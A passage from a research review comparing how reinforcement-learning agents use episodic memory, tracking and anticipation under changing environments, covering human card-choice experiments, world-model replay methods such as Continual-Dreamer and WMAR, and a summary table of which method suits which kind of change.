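When food alternates daily between two corners, it is always in the corner where it was two days earlier. The planner learns this from its records of how well memories of each age predict the food's location, so it uses recalled events to anticipate the next location. With four corners in a fixed order, two days of memory are too few, but five are enough. When the order is random, a longer memory helps the planner list the possible corners but not choose between them. With four corners in random order and five days of memory, the planner did about as well as the first agent, which took around 160 steps in these tests.

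The agents had the same number of days to learn, but not the same information, because some could smell food and others could estimate their position. The researchers did not account for how much computation each agent used, and this omission favours the planner.

### When people rely on single memories

In Madani and colleagues' grid, more change makes memories less useful, but a study of people found the opposite. Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy (2022), in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory*, had 254 young adults choose repeatedly between cards from two decks. At any time, one deck paid 63 cents on average and the other 37. The better deck switched every 10 trials on average in one condition and every 20 in the other.

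Each card also showed an object. If a participant chose a card, its object could appear once more, 9 to 30 trials later, with the same payoff as before. Participants could therefore choose by a running estimate of each deck's value or by remembering what an object had paid. The researchers focused on trials where the two strategies favored different cards, such as when an object that had paid well appeared in the worse deck.

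Participants followed their memory of the object more often when the decks switched more often. The effect was small, with a regression coefficient of 0.092 and a 95% interval from 0.018 to 0.164. They also relied on this memory more when a model of their learning estimated that they were uncertain about the decks, such as just after a switch. A second sample of 223 people showed the same effects. Participants who later remembered the objects better had relied more on their memory of them.

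The two studies differ in what changes. In the deck study, an object's payoff stayed the same, so faster switching made the deck estimates worse without making the memories out of date. In the grid study, the remembered barriers themselves changed. Frequent change is therefore a reason to rely on memory only if the remembered facts are likely to stay true. Nicholas and colleagues compared recall and tracking fairly by giving every participant both sources of information, but they did not test anticipation.

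### The same experience, used differently

Differences in data, sensors or computation complicate many of these comparisons. Several experiments from 2026 reduce the problem by giving each method the same experience. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* does this in its maze of rings and gates. Across the maze, the state of one ring's gate matches that of the next with probability 0.9. Four methods had to predict the next gate:

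- The reactive method uses no earlier episodes.
- The episodic method reuses a stored transition if it matches exactly.
- The position-specific method learns a separate probability for each location.
- The shared method learns one probability for all locations.

After 64 episodes, the shared method was right 89.8% of the time, almost the 90% maximum, and route corrections per episode fell from 1.7 to 0.4. At a location missing from all the training episodes, the shared method was still right 89.8% of the time, while the other three were right about 57% of the time. When neighbouring gates matched only half the time, extra experience didn't help.

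The prediction also changed how the agent moved. In 15 runs where a change blocked the planned route, the agent with the shared method finished in an average of 34.7 seconds, compared with 42.3 seconds for the reactive agent. In 15 runs where the change did not affect the best route, their times were identical.

The shared method had an important advantage because it had a built-in assumption that all locations follow the same rule. An episodic memory that searched without regard to location could have found useful examples elsewhere in the maze. The result is therefore strong evidence for learning how changes are related, but weaker evidence against memory search in general.

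*MemTransfer* (2026) also finds that exact records transfer less well than more general knowledge. It compares several forms of memory when an agent starts from a different place than in its stored demonstrations. Episodic memory worked well from a nearby start but helped less from a distant one. A summary of landmarks, passages and object locations was less sensitive to the starting point, since the scene had not changed. Additional demonstrations helped episodic memory more than the summary. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four raised episodic memory's success rate from a new start by 14.3 percentage points.

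Retrieval can still provide help that fixed knowledge doesn't. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), an agent with retrieval and four without it attempted the same 100 episodes, and 29 were solvable only with retrieval. Those 29 did not have unusually difficult starting positions. An exploratory analysis suggests that retrieval helped by supplying a good direction in every round, whereas a built-in rule corrected the agent only once, at the start.

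*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* compares two ways to preserve old skills using the same stored experience. One trains the actor to copy successful stored episodes. The other uses the world model to simulate new attempts from stored situations, then trains the actor to copy the best quarter of them. Both methods made the same number of updates on a series of four grid-world tasks.

Both methods kept all four skills above the required level in all three runs, while ordinary replay failed every time. On the task that agents most often forgot, the average score was 0.815 with imagined attempts and 0.684 with recorded ones, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.24. Copying recorded episodes needed less computation per update, so a designer might still prefer it. Imagined attempts may help because they show the actor situations its current behaviour leads to, while recorded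 ones come from older versions of the policy.

### World models trained on selected memories

Most combined systems use memory to protect a world model from forgetting. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, Continual-Dreamer, which builds on DreamerV2 and keeps one replay buffer across all tasks.

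DreamerV2 normally discards its oldest data when the buffer is full, which eventually removes every record of an early task. Kessler and colleagues therefore tested several ways to select experience:

- Reservoir sampling stores a new episode with probability n/t, where n is the buffer's capacity and t is the number of episodes so far. With room for 1,000 episodes, the 4,000th has a 25% chance of entry.
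- Coverage maximisation favours episodes that differ from those already stored.
- Other rules leave the buffer's contents alone and choose what to train on, favouring episodes with high reward or uncertain predictions, or mixing old and recent episodes equally.

After four tasks of equal length, reservoir sampling fills about a quarter of the buffer with data from each. Continual-Dreamer also rewards the agent for visiting situations where several copies of a prediction network disagree. A new task tends to cause disagreement, so the agent explores it without needing a signal that the task has changed.

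On two sets of grid-based games, Continual-Dreamer outperformed earlier methods that also work without such a signal, the main one being CLEAR. But Kessler and colleagues assume that different tasks have different states, so old records do not contradict new ones. The LoCA test breaks this assumption by changing the reward in a familiar place.

Yang, Kuhlmann and Kowadlo (2024), in *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of storing a random sample of an agent's whole history when the total buffer size is fixed. Their agent, WMAR, extends DreamerV3 and has two buffers of about 262,000 steps each, one for the latest steps and one for the random sample. They compared it with a DreamerV3 agent that used the same total memory only for recent experience.

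WMAR splits its records into pieces of 512 steps so a few long episodes don't fill the buffer. Half of each training batch comes from the long-term sample. By the end of four equally long tasks, the first therefore supplies about an eighth of the training data.

The researchers trained both agents on four Atari games in sequence, and separately on versions of one platform game, CoinRun, with different graphics. They scaled the scores so that 0 was random play and 1 was the level reached by training on that game alone. Forgetting here counts from the end of training on each game. Forward transfer compares the average score during training on each game with the average when the agent learns that game alone, so −0.4 means 40% lower. These are medians over five runs:

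| Games | Agent | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | WMAR | 0.071 | −0.392 |
| Four Atari games | DreamerV3 | 0.665 | 1.049 |
| Versions of CoinRun | WMAR | −0.077 | 0.316 |
| Versions of CoinRun | DreamerV3 | −0.019 | 0.300 |

On the Atari games, the long-term sample prevented most of the forgetting but slowed learning. DreamerV3's high forward transfer came largely from the last game, and its results varied widely between runs. The researchers tested only one order of games. On CoinRun, the agents differed little because practice on one version helped with the others. A negative value for forgetting means performance on earlier versions kept improving.

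A world model can also replace stored data. *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with A Life-Long World Model* (2023) keeps copies of the earlier world model and policy and uses them to generate practice sequences for old tasks. This avoids storing all the old observations, but any errors in the copied world model can pass into the new one.

### Memory for what the model has not learned

Episodic memory can also supply predictions while a world model is still learning. Coda-Forno, Yu and colleagues, in *Leveraging Episodic Memory to Improve World Models for Reinforcement Learning*, added such a memory to DreamerV2:

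1. As the world model trains, the memory stores the 1% of transitions that differ most from its predictions.
2. When the agent imagines future steps, several prediction networks show how uncertain the model is.
3. For the most uncertain 5% of these steps, the agent replaces the model's prediction with a weighted average of the five nearest memories for the same action.
4. As the model becomes more certain about a stored transition, the agent removes it from memory.

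The agent also forgets memories it hasn't used for a long time and keeps the most surprising ones longer. The weights resemble those of episodic control, but the agent averages predicted states instead of rewards.

Over five runs per game, the added memory improved learning in three of six Atari games, all with rare rewards, and mostly early in training. In one of the three, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers compared imagined sequences with what happened when the agent took the same actions. The ordinary model's sequence showed the character stuck on a ladder, while the version with memory predicted the jump that followed.

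The agents had the same amount of experience, but memory searches required extra computation, and Coda-Forno and colleagues describe search time as a serious limitation. Old memories can also become hard to find as the network changes how it encodes states. The games' rules stayed fixed, so the experiment does not show how well this design copes with environmental change. When rules can change, a large prediction error could mean either that the model has yet to learn something or that the rules have changed. Recent memories would help in both cases, but old memories would help only if the rules had stayed the same.

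Another combination gives retrieved observations to the world model as additional input. *Learning What to Recall* (2026) trains a system to choose which past views will help a video model predict what an agent sees when it returns to a place. In an unchanging Minecraft world, predictions of revisited places had 17% to 19% less visual error than with earlier retrieval methods that used the same kinds of cue. The paper also uses simulated homes in which the agent can make its own memories out of date by moving objects.

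### Which method suits which change

Few experiments test tracking, recall and anticipation under the same change, so the table below combines results from different tasks, including those in earlier sections. Most of the results come from simulations, and some rest partly on calculation or proof. "Favoured" means a method did better than at least one of the others, and "no direct evidence" marks cells without a relevant test.

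| Kind of change | Tracking | Recall | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and permanent, without warning | Favoured | Old records mislead if they conflict with the new rules | No direct evidence |
| Steady drift | Works, with a lag | No direct evidence | Favoured once the trend is clear |
| Conditions repeat on a schedule | Late after each change | Helps if the memory covers a full cycle, but no direct comparison with anticipation | Favoured over tracking |
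| Old conditions return at random times | Has to relearn them | Favoured if the agent can recognise them quickly | Knowing the time does not help |
| A regular pattern of change reaches a new place | Late | Exact records hardly help | Favoured |
| The goal moves without warning, but the layout stays the same | Favoured if the agent updates a model and replans | Old rewards mislead unless the agent removes them | No direct evidence |
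| New tasks arrive, and old ones still matter | Forgets old tasks | Favoured, including replay to train a world model | No direct evidence |
| Frequent change without a pattern | Limited by the time needed to learn each change | Favoured only for facts that stay true | No benefit |
| The agent's own actions cause the change | No direct evidence | No direct evidence | Works if the forecast includes the agent's effect |
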